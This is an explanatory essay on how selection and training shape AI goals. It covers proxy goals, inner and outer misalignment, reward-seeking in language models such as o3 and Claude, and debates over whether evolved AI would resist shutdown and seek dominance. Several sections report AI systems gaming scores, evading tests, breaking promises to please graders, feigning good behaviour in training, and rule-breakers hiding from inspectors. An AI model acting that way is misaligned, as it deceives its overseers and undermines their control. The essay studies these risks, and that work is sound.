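If the neurons needed for this strategy reduce a player's payoff by 0.2, they are worth having once p exceeds 5%. Below that, conditional cooperators meet too few of their own kind to make up for the loss. When nearly everyone cooperates, a player with no neurons can cooperate every time and get the same payoff of 6 without losing the 0.2, so the smallest networks spread. Defectors can then exploit them, and cooperation collapses. The simulated populations went through cycles like this.

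McNally and colleagues also found signs of an arms race. In the snowdrift game, the advantage of larger networks increased as more players adapted to what their opponents did. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. Some networks evolved to forgive a first betrayal, some to give up on opponents who nearly always defected, and some to cooperate at first and then cheat.

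In González-Forero and Gardner's model of human evolution, cooperation made brains smaller because people could rely on a partner's skills. McNally and colleagues' players had no skills to share, and their partners could cheat them. The two results are compatible if cooperation favours larger brains when it is hard to know whom to trust, and smaller brains when a trusted partner can do part of the thinking.

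The arms race may not have gone far, since larger networks had an advantage only during parts of the cycles and no network could have more than 20 of these neurons. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with more neurons cooperated less on average.

### Charging for connections

Brains need material and energy for their wiring as well as their neurons, and long connections delay signals. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the pressure to reduce wiring makes brains modular, with many connections within clusters of neurons and few between them. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this by evolving networks that took eight pixels as input. The task was to detect whether both the left and right halves contained an object, defined as one of several patterns.

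The team evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, selecting for accuracy alone in 50 runs and for both accuracy and short connections in another 50. They measured modularity with a score called Q, which compares the number of connections inside clusters with the number expected by chance. A network of two equal, unconnected halves has a Q of 0.5.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and short connections |
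|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with the left and right inputs in separate clusters | 0% | 56% |
| Accuracy of the median network | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt when the task changed from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt when it changed from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The extra requirement raised accuracy, although it might have been expected to lower it. Clune and colleagues suggest that networks with fewer connections have fewer settings to get right, and that a mutation in one cluster is less likely to disrupt the others. Tangled networks can also solve the task perfectly, so selection for accuracy alone does not push a population away from them, even when the population has stopped improving.

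Deleting connections at random did not have the same effect as selecting for networks with fewer connections. When the team made mutation ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one, the networks became neither sparser nor more modular.

The gain in adaptability comes partly from the choice of tasks. The "both sides" and "either side" tasks need the same two judgements, so a network with a separate cluster for each judgement only has to combine them differently. The gain would probably be smaller if the new task divided into different judgements.

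According to *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), connection costs also lead to hierarchy, in which modules contain smaller modules, and networks without such costs don't become hierarchical even when the task is. The effect on modularity doesn't require evolution. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), networks became steadily more modular during training as the penalty for distance increased.

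However, separate clusters don't necessarily do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, linked two dense networks that had to communicate to solve a task, and found that the networks specialised only when extremely few links connected them. Clune and colleagues looked for specialisation directly and found, in 39% of the runs with connection costs, one neuron that gave the right answer for the left side and another that gave the right answer for the right side. They found no such pairs in the other runs.

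### How high to set the charge

A designer who penalizes size has to decide how much fitness to subtract for each part. Suppose that, under the Cape Town formula, an agent could gain a new ability that brings in one more item of food per trial, but only once 50 extra parts were all in place.

| Charge | Cost of 25 parts, which bring in nothing yet | Cost of all 50 parts, which bring in 1 item |
|---|---|---|
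| A tenth of Cape Town's | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Cape Town's | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ten times Cape Town's | 1 | 2 |

At ten times the Cape Town charge, the penalty for the ability's size exceeds its benefit, so growth stops even though the agent would forage better. At a tenth of the Cape Town charge, the penalty for a half-built ability is so small that the ability may survive by luck until it is complete, but useless parts may survive too. At the Cape Town charge itself, the finished ability is well worth having, but the charge works against it at every step until it is complete. A charge removes waste, but some of that waste may be raw material for later improvements.

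An earlier Cape Town experiment suggests that the right penalty for network size also depends on the task. In *Energy and Complexity in Evolving Collective Robot Bodies and Brains* (2020), Hallauer and Nitschke evolved teams of 20 simulated robots to push blocks into a collection area. Larger networks drained the robots' batteries faster. When one or two robots could move any block, this penalty made the networks about 37% simpler without reducing performance. When some or most of the blocks needed three robots, teams evolved with the penalty did roughly a quarter worse than teams evolved without it.

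Smaller networks may not fully explain the loss. Robots stopped working when their batteries ran out, and the energy deducted for network size cut their working lives by about half. Hallauer and Nitschke therefore can't tell how much of the loss came from simpler networks and how much from having less time. The 2025 foraging experiment avoided this problem by giving every agent the full 100 steps.

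Clune and colleagues avoided setting a fixed penalty for connections. Their algorithm usually compared two networks on accuracy alone. A quarter of the time it also included connection cost, and then one network beat another only if it was no worse on either measure and better on at least one. A network could therefore survive a mutation that added to its connection cost but improved its accuracy. The results held when the algorithm counted connection cost every time, so the method doesn't seem to need fine-tuning, at least on this task.

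The designer has to find by trial and error how much food to deduct from an agent for having a larger network. A larger network uses more computing, which leaves less of the budget for other lives, but that doesn't determine how many items of food to deduct per FLOP. The Cape Town team is now testing different deductions to find the point at which performance starts to fall.

All of these networks are tiny. The 2025 foragers started with 254 parts, and Clune and colleagues' networks could have at most 23 neurons (including inputs) and 106 connections. The Harvard agents had at least 10,000 weights, and large language models have billions. If a network started with 7 billion weights, adding one more would carry almost no penalty under the Cape Town formula, and selection could respond only when very large blocks of weights were added or removed.

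The tasks are equally small. Once a network answers correctly for all 256 patterns of eight pixels, a larger one can't do better, so a penalty on size can only help. Results on such a task don't show how the penalty would affect agents that still had a lot to learn.

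## What selection makes agents pursue

A penalty on size shrinks networks because it makes size affect fitness. An agent's goal affects fitness only through what the agent does. If two agents with different goals always behave alike and use the same amount of energy, they are equally fit, and selection can't favour one over the other.

Imagine agents on an island with three foods:

| Food | Sweetness (0 to 10) | Calories per meal |
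|---|---|---|
| Ripe berries | 8 | 60 |
| Unripe berries | 4 | 30 |
| Leaves | 1 | 10 |

One kind of agent eats the sweetest food it can find, and another kind eats the food with the most calories. At first, both make the same choices because sweeter food always has more calories. Then a passing ship spills a crate of saccharin tablets, which are sweeter than the berries the agents have been eating but have no calories. The sweetness-seekers fill up on tablets, while the calorie-seekers go on eating berries. Their goals were different all along, but nobody could have discovered this by watching them before the tablets arrived.

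Sweetness is a proxy goal, something an agent pursues because it went with fitness in the past.

### The covariance between a goal and fitness

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, write it as

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

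Here s is how much of the trait an individual has, T is the population's average of s, and Δs is how much an individual's offspring differ from it in that trait. An individual's ω is the number of copies it leaves divided by the population's average. The equation comes from subtracting the old average, E[s], from the new one, E[ω(s + Δs)], which weights individuals by how many copies they leave. The difference is E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ω Δs]. Because ω averages 1, the first two terms together equal the covariance of ω and s, which measures selection. The last term covers mutation and anything else that makes offspring unlike their parents.

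On the island, let s be 1 for calorie-seekers and 0 for sweetness-seekers. Each kind makes up half the population. Offspring inherit their parent's goal exactly, so only the covariance matters.

| Situation | Offspring per sweetness-seeker | Offspring per calorie-seeker | Covariance | Calorie-seekers in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tablets | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| After the tablets | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 75% |
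| Before the tablets, if calorie-seekers need a larger brain | 4 | 3.8 | −0.013 | 48.7% |

When the covariance is zero, chance decides which goal survives. The last row is probably more realistic, because tasting sugar is easier than working out how much energy a food will provide. If the larger brain that calorie-seekers need reduces their number of offspring by 5%, they make up less than 1% of the population after 100 generations, so nearly everyone seeks sweetness by the time the tablets arrive. The break-even rule for brains therefore applies to goals too, and it favours proxies that need a smaller brain, as long as they work.

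A trait can covary with fitness without being useful. If most sharp-eyed agents happened to seek sweetness, sweetness-seeking would spread along with sharp eyes. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". Their example, the half-metre tail of the male long-tailed widowbird, is a poor one. They say the tail accompanies fitness without causing it, but in the 1982 experiment they cite, males whose tails were lengthened with glued-on feathers had more success in mating.

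### Agents that inherit a sense of what is good

Evolution can also leave much of an agent's behaviour to learning and supply only a standard for the agent to learn from. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, built an early simulation of this kind to find out whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid and trees to hide in. Each had two small neural networks:

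- The evaluation network rated the agent's situation with a single number. The agent inherited this network and could not change it.
- The action network chose which way to move. The agent inherited its starting weights, but learning changed them.

At every step, the agent compared its new rating with the previous one. Learning made the last action more likely in similar situations if the rating had risen, and less likely if it had fallen. An agent would therefore learn to approach whatever it rated highly when nearby, whether that was food or a predator. The agents reproduced whenever they had stored enough energy, and no programmer scored them. The "happiness" network in Ecotwin, the ecosystem simulator described earlier, works in much the same way as the rating.

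Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, report that in Ackley and Littman's simulated world, populations with both evolution and learning survived longest. Those with learning alone survived almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. Ackley and Littman published neither their code nor most of their settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

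| Agents | Average survival of the population, in steps | Trials that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement, no network | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 92 |

Surprisingly, evolution alone did worse than moving at random, although 2,000 steps gave it little time to improve anything. It also added little to learning. Letting selection improve both the evaluations and the starting behaviour raised survival by only 60 steps, or about 6%, over populations that only learned.

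Mitchell and Forrest describe how the inherited genes concerned with food changed over longer runs, which matters to anyone hoping to breed agents with particular goals. In early generations, the genes for rating nearby food as good stayed much the same across the population, while the genes for initial behaviour varied. Later the pattern reversed. At first an agent had to learn to approach food, which it could do only if it rated food correctly. Once agents were born approaching food, a poor rating did less harm, so selection no longer kept the ratings uniform. The covariance between the evaluation and fitness had presumably shrunk.

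Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that animals first have to learn gradually becomes inborn. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in 1987 with networks of 20 connections, where only one of about a million possible settings worked. Genes could fix a connection or leave it open, and each network could make 1,000 random guesses at the open ones. A network with ten connections fixed correctly and ten open has 1,024 possibilities to try, so it has a 62% chance of finding the answer. Learning thus gave an advantage to networks with only half their connections fixed correctly, and evolution then fixed the rest, whereas it never found the answer without learning.

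So a goal can decay after it has taught agents a behaviour, while the behaviour persists. The agents would still appear to have the original goal, at least until they needed to learn something new. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength. Ackley and Littman kept one successful population running far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

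In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that an animal's way of judging its actions has to evolve together with those actions. A designer could avoid the decay by fixing the evaluation by hand, but would then need to know which evaluation to choose.

### The inner reward that leads to the most fitness

The obvious choice is to reward agents for fitness itself. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this works best. They defined the optimal reward as

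r* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the whole life of an agent that learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness it achieves. The candidates include a reward for fitness itself, so the best reward can do no worse than that one. It might do better.

Singh and colleagues put agents on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. The agents used a standard form of reinforcement learning, and their fitness was the number of meals they ate in a life of 10,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards and compared the best of them with the best reward that depended only on eating.

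| Situation | Best reward overall | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, opening one box while the other is open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, opening one box while the other is closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
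| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The best reward made agents value opening boxes, which added nothing to fitness. These agents learned to run back and forth between the two boxes. This got them food faster, because an open box took ten steps to close on average and running to the other box usually took fewer. Agents with the other reward mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close.

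In a second version, lives lasted 20,000 steps and no food appeared during the first half. The agents with the best reward function opened the empty boxes anyway. When food arrived, they already knew how to open the boxes and began eating at once. Someone who watched only the first half could reasonably have concluded that these agents wanted to open boxes and had no interest in food.

The extra reward helped because the agents had limited time to learn. An agent rewarded only for eating learns little until it happens to eat, whereas a reward for opening boxes leads it toward eating. Some of the 54,000 rewards, though, made agents open boxes even more often, at the expense of eating.

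Singh and colleagues used tiny worlds and found the rewards by trying them in turn, rather than evolving them. But the reasoning applies to any agent that can't learn everything from fitness alone, which includes every animal. So even a perfect search for the rewards that maximize fitness would often give agents goals other than fitness.

### High scores that nobody intended

When a programmer defines fitness, the score is a stand-in for what the programmer wants. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and dozens of colleagues, collects researchers' stories of what can go wrong.

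Karl Sims, whose creatures fought over a cube, also bred creatures to travel fast across land. Some evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them quickly for as long as the test lasted. To prevent this, Sims let each creature settle before timing it.

Another project evolved repairs for faulty computer programs. When the faulty program was one that sorted lists, the score depended on whether the numbers in the output were in order. One evolved program returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in a file. One evolved program deleted the file, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to every program in the population.

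The third case involved self-copying programs like those in Tierra. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed level for a while, then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they met those inputs. Ofria switched to inputs like those in the main environment. The programs then evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so a mutant that used it half the time had an even chance of passing. In the end, Ofria had to monitor how fast the programs copied in the main environment.

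Ofria's test removed mutants that copied fast while it was checking them, but mutants survived if they copied fast only outside it. The programs didn't have to understand that they were being tested or want to deceive anyone.

In all three cases, the programs did well on a score that measured the wrong thing. The island and the boxes show a separate problem, because the agents there acquired other goals even though the measure of fitness was exactly right. AI researchers call the first problem outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment, and fixing the score solves only the first.

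### Sugar, contraception and trained AI

People are the best-known example of the second problem. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sweetness was a sign of ripe fruit. Their descendants buy diet drinks, which provide the sweetness without the energy. Selection also favoured a desire for sex, but people use contraception, generally in order to have fewer offspring.

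In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, used this history to illustrate a possible danger in machine learning. Most organisms, such as plants, follow built-in responses, but people plan how to reach their own goals. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might likewise produce a network that plans, and that its goal might differ from the one its developers trained it for. They also explained why selection might favor a proxy goal. A baby that cared only about its number of descendants would have to work out how a stubbed toe could affect that number, but a baby that wants to avoid pain doesn't need to.

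They also described a worse possibility, in which a network with the wrong goal understands that it is in training and behaves well to keep its developers from changing that goal. It would then score as well as a network with the right goal.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejected the comparison with evolution in two essays of 2023, which mainly addressed versions of it by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Pope had several objections:

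- Evolution never trained anyone's brain directly. It selected genomes, which set up the brain's reward circuits and its ways of learning, and people then acquired most of their values during their lives. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights directly, which makes it more like learning within a lifetime.
- People who like ice cream did not learn to like fruit and then apply the lesson wrongly. They ate ice cream, and their brains rewarded them for it. A modern childhood is a different course of training from an ancestral one, so a different result is no surprise.
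- Developers can watch what a network learns and change its training. Evolution could not foresee diet drinks or respond to them within a lifetime.

These objections greatly weaken the human case as a forecast for language models. Evolution gave people the wrong goals, but it had much less control over the brain than developers have over a network. Still, the argument from the island does not depend on genomes. If two networks give the same outputs on every training example, they have the same error, so the examples don't distinguish them. The starting weights and the changes that reduce the error fastest determine which one gradient descent reaches. Gradient descent might reach the right one more reliably than evolution would, but only experiments can show whether it does.

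Pope's first objection is less comforting for anyone who wants to evolve general AI, because the human analogy fits agents like Ackley and Littman's much better than it fits a language model. Like people, these agents have two levels, with selection shaping a sense of what is good and each agent learning from it.

### Language models that side with the grader

The 2026 experiments study models trained by gradient descent, not evolved agents that reproduce and die. Reinforcement learning resembles selection because it makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Soubki and colleagues apply the Price equation to this process by treating each prompt-answer pair as an individual. Its fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before.

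In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model, with half a billion weights, on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggestion from "another person", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In a separate test, the models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion.

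A model that can't yet do the sum scores 25% by guessing and 50% by following a suggestion that is right half the time. Following the suggestion earns more reward, so training can reinforce it before the model has learned arithmetic. The suggestion is a proxy for the correct answer, as sweetness is for calories.

The equation closely matched the measured changes. It is true by definition, so the match doesn't confirm a theory of training, but it does show that a developer can estimate from a sample of answers which unrewarded traits are spreading. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. It uses the same kind of equation as the rock-paper-scissors example, and the inputs are each behaviour's starting share and its advantage under the reward. The Beam developers set one constant from a single run and compared the predictions with the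 results of 318 runs. They found that the two factors together predicted behaviour better than the starting share alone.

None of this reveals a model's goal. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and one whose goal is a high score will behave alike whenever the grader, the automated process that scores their answers, rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these goals by changing what models believed about the grader, which serves the same purpose as spilling saccharin on the island.

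The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took two versions of OpenAI's model o3 from an early and a late stage of the same reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve ability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

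| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues have some evidence that the late version didn't just absorb the documents better. It comes from 14 programming tests in which the documents were about style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or developers, models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between other parties and left out the grader, their effect changed little. The strength of the trend varied between tests.

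In a further experiment, the team compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat for reward. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating one by 86.

These results show that a model's beliefs about the grader affected its behavior, but they don't show why. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to cover both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, because the two act alike while a grader is present.

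One explanation for the trend is that reward-seeking, or trying to please the grader, works on every task, while most habits work on only a few. As a rough illustration, suppose that each reinforcement multiplies a behavior's odds by 1.1, and that 100 rounds of training are split equally among ten kinds of task. A habit that suits one kind is reinforced ten times, so its odds rise 2.6-fold. Reward-seeking is reinforced in all 100 rounds, so its odds rise nearly 14,000-fold, and it can become dominant even if it starts out very rare. *Physics of RL* develops a similar toy model, in which reward-seeking that starts out rarer needs more varied training to take over. It is still only a hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

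If this is right, it poses a difficulty for Clune's plan and the ecosystem proposals. They rely on varied environments to produce general ability, but the same variety may favour a general way of scoring well over the particular habits a designer hoped to instil.

However, reward-seeking doesn't have to drive everything a model does. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated inventively on graded tasks, but it was no worse than ordinary Claude at refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to help with the plot or escape when they told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

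## The dispute over whether evolved AI would want to survive and dominate

Many proxy goals stop working when the environment changes, as sweetness did on the island once the saccharin arrived. Staying alive and gathering resources are more dependable goals because they help an animal leave offspring in almost any environment. A general AI produced by evolution might therefore have a drive to survive and to control whatever it needs, and people might be unable to switch it off. Researchers disagree about whether competition between developers is already pushing AI toward these drives or away from them.

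### Hendrycks's argument

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies, and between armies, could produce selfish AI without anybody intending it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI development meets the conditions for natural selection, since AI systems vary, new versions resemble old ones, and some spread more than others.
2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
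3. Competition will weaken people's control over which AI systems spread, which leaves natural selection to decide.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably act to spread themselves, whatever this does to people.

AI development seems to meet the conditions for natural selection, but little follows from that alone. Web browsers are one of Hendrycks's own examples. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built Internet Explorer's replacement on the same technology as Chrome. Browsers vary, inherit features and succeed or fail, but they have no drive to survive.

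Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI that takes over someone's job can count as selfish in this sense. The broad definition makes the conclusion easier to support but less alarming, because AIs that are selfish in this sense might not want anything.

Other examples are more worrying. If one company orders its agents never to break the law and a rival orders its agents not to get caught, the rival's agents have all the same options plus some profitable illegal ones. They will tend to do better, and other companies will copy them. An AI that a company's daily operations depend on will also last longer than one that works alone, because it is harder to remove.

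A small advantage in copying is enough to make a rare behavior common if the advantage persists. Imagine a company with 10,000 agents, 1% of which break rules when they benefit from it. If each rule-breaker leaves, on average, 5% more copies than each honest agent in every round of copying, rule-breakers make up 57% of the agents after 100 rounds and over 99% after 200.

Evolution does sometimes produce altruism, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes would protect people. One is kinship. Natural selection can favour helping a relative when

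r × b > c

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the relative gains (both counted in offspring), and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so the relative has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. People and AI systems have no common descent, so r is zero and no benefit is large enough.

Another cause is reciprocity, in which animals help those that may later help them. Hendrycks expects this to work between people and AI only while people have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and a far more capable AI might likewise gain little from cooperating with people.

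The premise about weakening control rests mainly on how AI development has gone so far. Engineers could read the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but neural networks learn their own rules. Developers have discovered some of these networks' abilities only after release. Hendrycks expects companies to check their agents less and less if months pass without a mistake. A careful developer could not prevent this alone, because less careful rivals would win customers. Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as certain, and suggests countering it by designing the agents' motives carefully, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

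### Who controls reproduction

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they object that Hendrycks uses the term in two senses. The conditions cover any kind of selection, including a farmer choosing which cows to breed, but the claim that selection produces selfishness is based on wild animals, whose breeding nobody controls.

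In dog breeding, the outcome of selection has depended on what the breeders wanted. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became gentle and obedient as a result. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and produced them through the same process of variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich therefore judge domestication by who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which animals breed, and domestic animals go feral if they escape and choose their own mates. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated. Developers decide which AI systems to build, release and discard, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself, so today's AI counts as fully domesticated.

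Control of this kind can reverse the trend in the imaginary company. Suppose inspectors find and delete 10% of the rule-breakers in each round. The ratio of rule-breakers to honest agents then changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 per round, so after 100 rounds fewer than one in 10,000 agents is a rule-breaker. The inspectors can miss most rule-breakers and still reduce their share, as long as they delete more than 4.8% per round.

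Competition between companies does not have to undermine such control. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from these industries in two ways. It has far more uses, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and engineers understand a large neural network much less well than a reactor. But farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes. This sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, but Boudry and Friederich see no reason why selecting without understanding the system should favour selfishness in particular.

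Unlike a potato, however, an AI that understood how people select it could behave differently during tests and hide selfish aims until after its release. Boudry and Friederich agree, but say such an AI would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Ofria's self-copying programs are a counterexample because they evolved to copy slowly only while he was testing them, even though they had no aims to hide. Still, the programs copied themselves, so the experiment supports the wider point that control of reproduction matters.

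Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" AI is not necessarily safe. For example, an army could breed AI to be as lethal as possible while controlling every copy.

They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen without a breeder. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined "Robotic Park", a walled area in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to reproduce. Boudry and Friederich would expect many generations of this contest to produce robots that seek dominance and resist being switched off. In Hahm's simulated world and the ecosystem simulators, survival also determines which agents reproduce, though on a far smaller scale. The domestication argument is a defence of AI as companies develop it today, but it counts against evolving general AI in a world without breeders.

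### Drexler's case against treating AI as a creature

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether AI development selects anything that resembles an animal. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that people expect an intelligent machine to protect itself because every intelligence they have met came from biological evolution. Natural selection tests whole organisms, and those that die before breeding pass on no genes, so every ability an animal has developed in a body that had to survive.

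In AI development, selection acts on weights, network designs, training procedures and data. Gradient descent reduces the error on the training tasks, and that error does not depend on whether the system will still exist next year. Developers can store a network, run a thousand copies for a minute and delete the copies without losing anything the network has learned. They also increasingly build systems from several models that work together on one task and then stop, so it is unclear what a drive for self-preservation would preserve.

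Drexler accepts that AI can still act as if it wanted to survive. *The Resource Frame*, a revised version of the essay from January 2026, explains that language models can imitate people who value their lives and seek power, because they learn from text such people wrote. Reinforcement learning or a design that keeps the same goal active for a long time might also have this effect. Drexler thinks developers can change this behaviour through training, whereas an animal's drive to survive shapes everything else about it.

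Drexler thinks the greater danger is that selection makes AI too good at pleasing people. Social media companies tuned their systems to hold users' attention, and the systems did, but they also caused addiction and political division.

The argument is strong for training but less complete for what happens afterwards. Companies and users also choose between whole systems when they decide which to install, copy or retire. Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals, so here the argument depends on the breeders, as Boudry and Friederich's does. The Darwin Gödel Machine also selects whole agents, although people choose the tasks.

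Drexler also says the two sides have different burdens of proof. Those who think capable AI must become dangerous need to show this for every possible design, while Drexler needs to show only that some designs stay under control. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks disaster is inevitable. But Hendrycks's claim is about which designs competition will favour. A safe design does not help much if companies choose another one.

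### Breeder and ecosystem settings

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The term covers AI systems that can be copied with inherited variation and so undergo selection. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, what evolves may include a system's components, its learning rules and the conditions in which it runs.

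The paper distinguishes a breeder setting, where people define success and control copying, from an ecosystem setting, where success means surviving and copying oneself. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that self-copying in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. Tierra's parasites are an example.

They think AI is getting closer to evolving in an ecosystem, though they don't claim it already does. They also think the danger could come well before general AI. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence. An AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually take resources that people need, even if it wasn't hostile to them.

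Such AI could evolve much faster than animals, because offspring could inherit what their parents had learned and would not have to wait for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the paper's suggestion that a language model could work out which abilities it needs to survive and copy itself, then find code that provides them. Bacteria similarly pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from very different bacteria.

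#### Why imperfect control selects for escape

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect any imperfect attempt to control the copying of AI to favor systems that avoid the control, because those systems go on to reproduce. In the same way, an antibiotic that kills most of the bacteria in a patient leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose the imaginary company has a new kind of rule-breaker that behaves well whenever inspectors are watching, so the inspectors delete only 1% of them each round.

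| Kind of agent | Copies per round, compared with an honest agent |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaker that does not hide | 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 |
| Rule-breaker that hides | 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.040 |
| Rule-breaker that hides, if hiding reduces its copies by 5% | 1.05 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.988 |

If one agent in 10,000 hides and hiding doesn't reduce the number of copies it makes, its descendants make up half the population after about 240 rounds. By then, the inspectors will have removed the rule-breakers they could detect and left those they couldn't. If hiding reduces an agent's copies by 5%, however, the honest agents outcompete those that hide.

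Imperfect control therefore favours rule-breakers that hide over those that don't, but the hidden ones spread only if they also do better than honest agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that human control of AI reproduction has to be absolute and complete. That seems too strict inside a company, where control can succeed by ensuring that rule-breakers do no better than honest agents. It is more reasonable for systems that might escape altogether, since a single escape could start a population that nobody inspects.

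#### Whether breeding is safe

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not think breeding is safe either. Farmers have selected animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect how easily the animals can be controlled, but developers select AI for intelligence, the main advantage people have over other animals. As AI gets closer to human intelligence, people may lose control of it even though they chose which systems reproduced.

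The paper proposes three kinds of control: restricting which systems can replicate, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection so that deceptive systems do badly. Published weights make central control of copying difficult, because anyone who has downloaded a model can copy and modify it.

### Boudry's commentary

Boudry replied to the paper at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and PNAS published a shorter version as a commentary. Boudry agrees that the two settings differ in the way the paper describes, since they match the earlier distinction between domesticated and feral AI. The reply deals with five of the paper's claims.

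The paper argues that when users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify a model, the result is closer to ecology than to farming. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, even with many breeders. Medieval farmers produced different crop varieties without a central plan because they wanted different things. A variety of breeders should therefore make it less likely that all AI becomes selfish. But it also gives selection more variants to act on, and any one that spreads well could become common.

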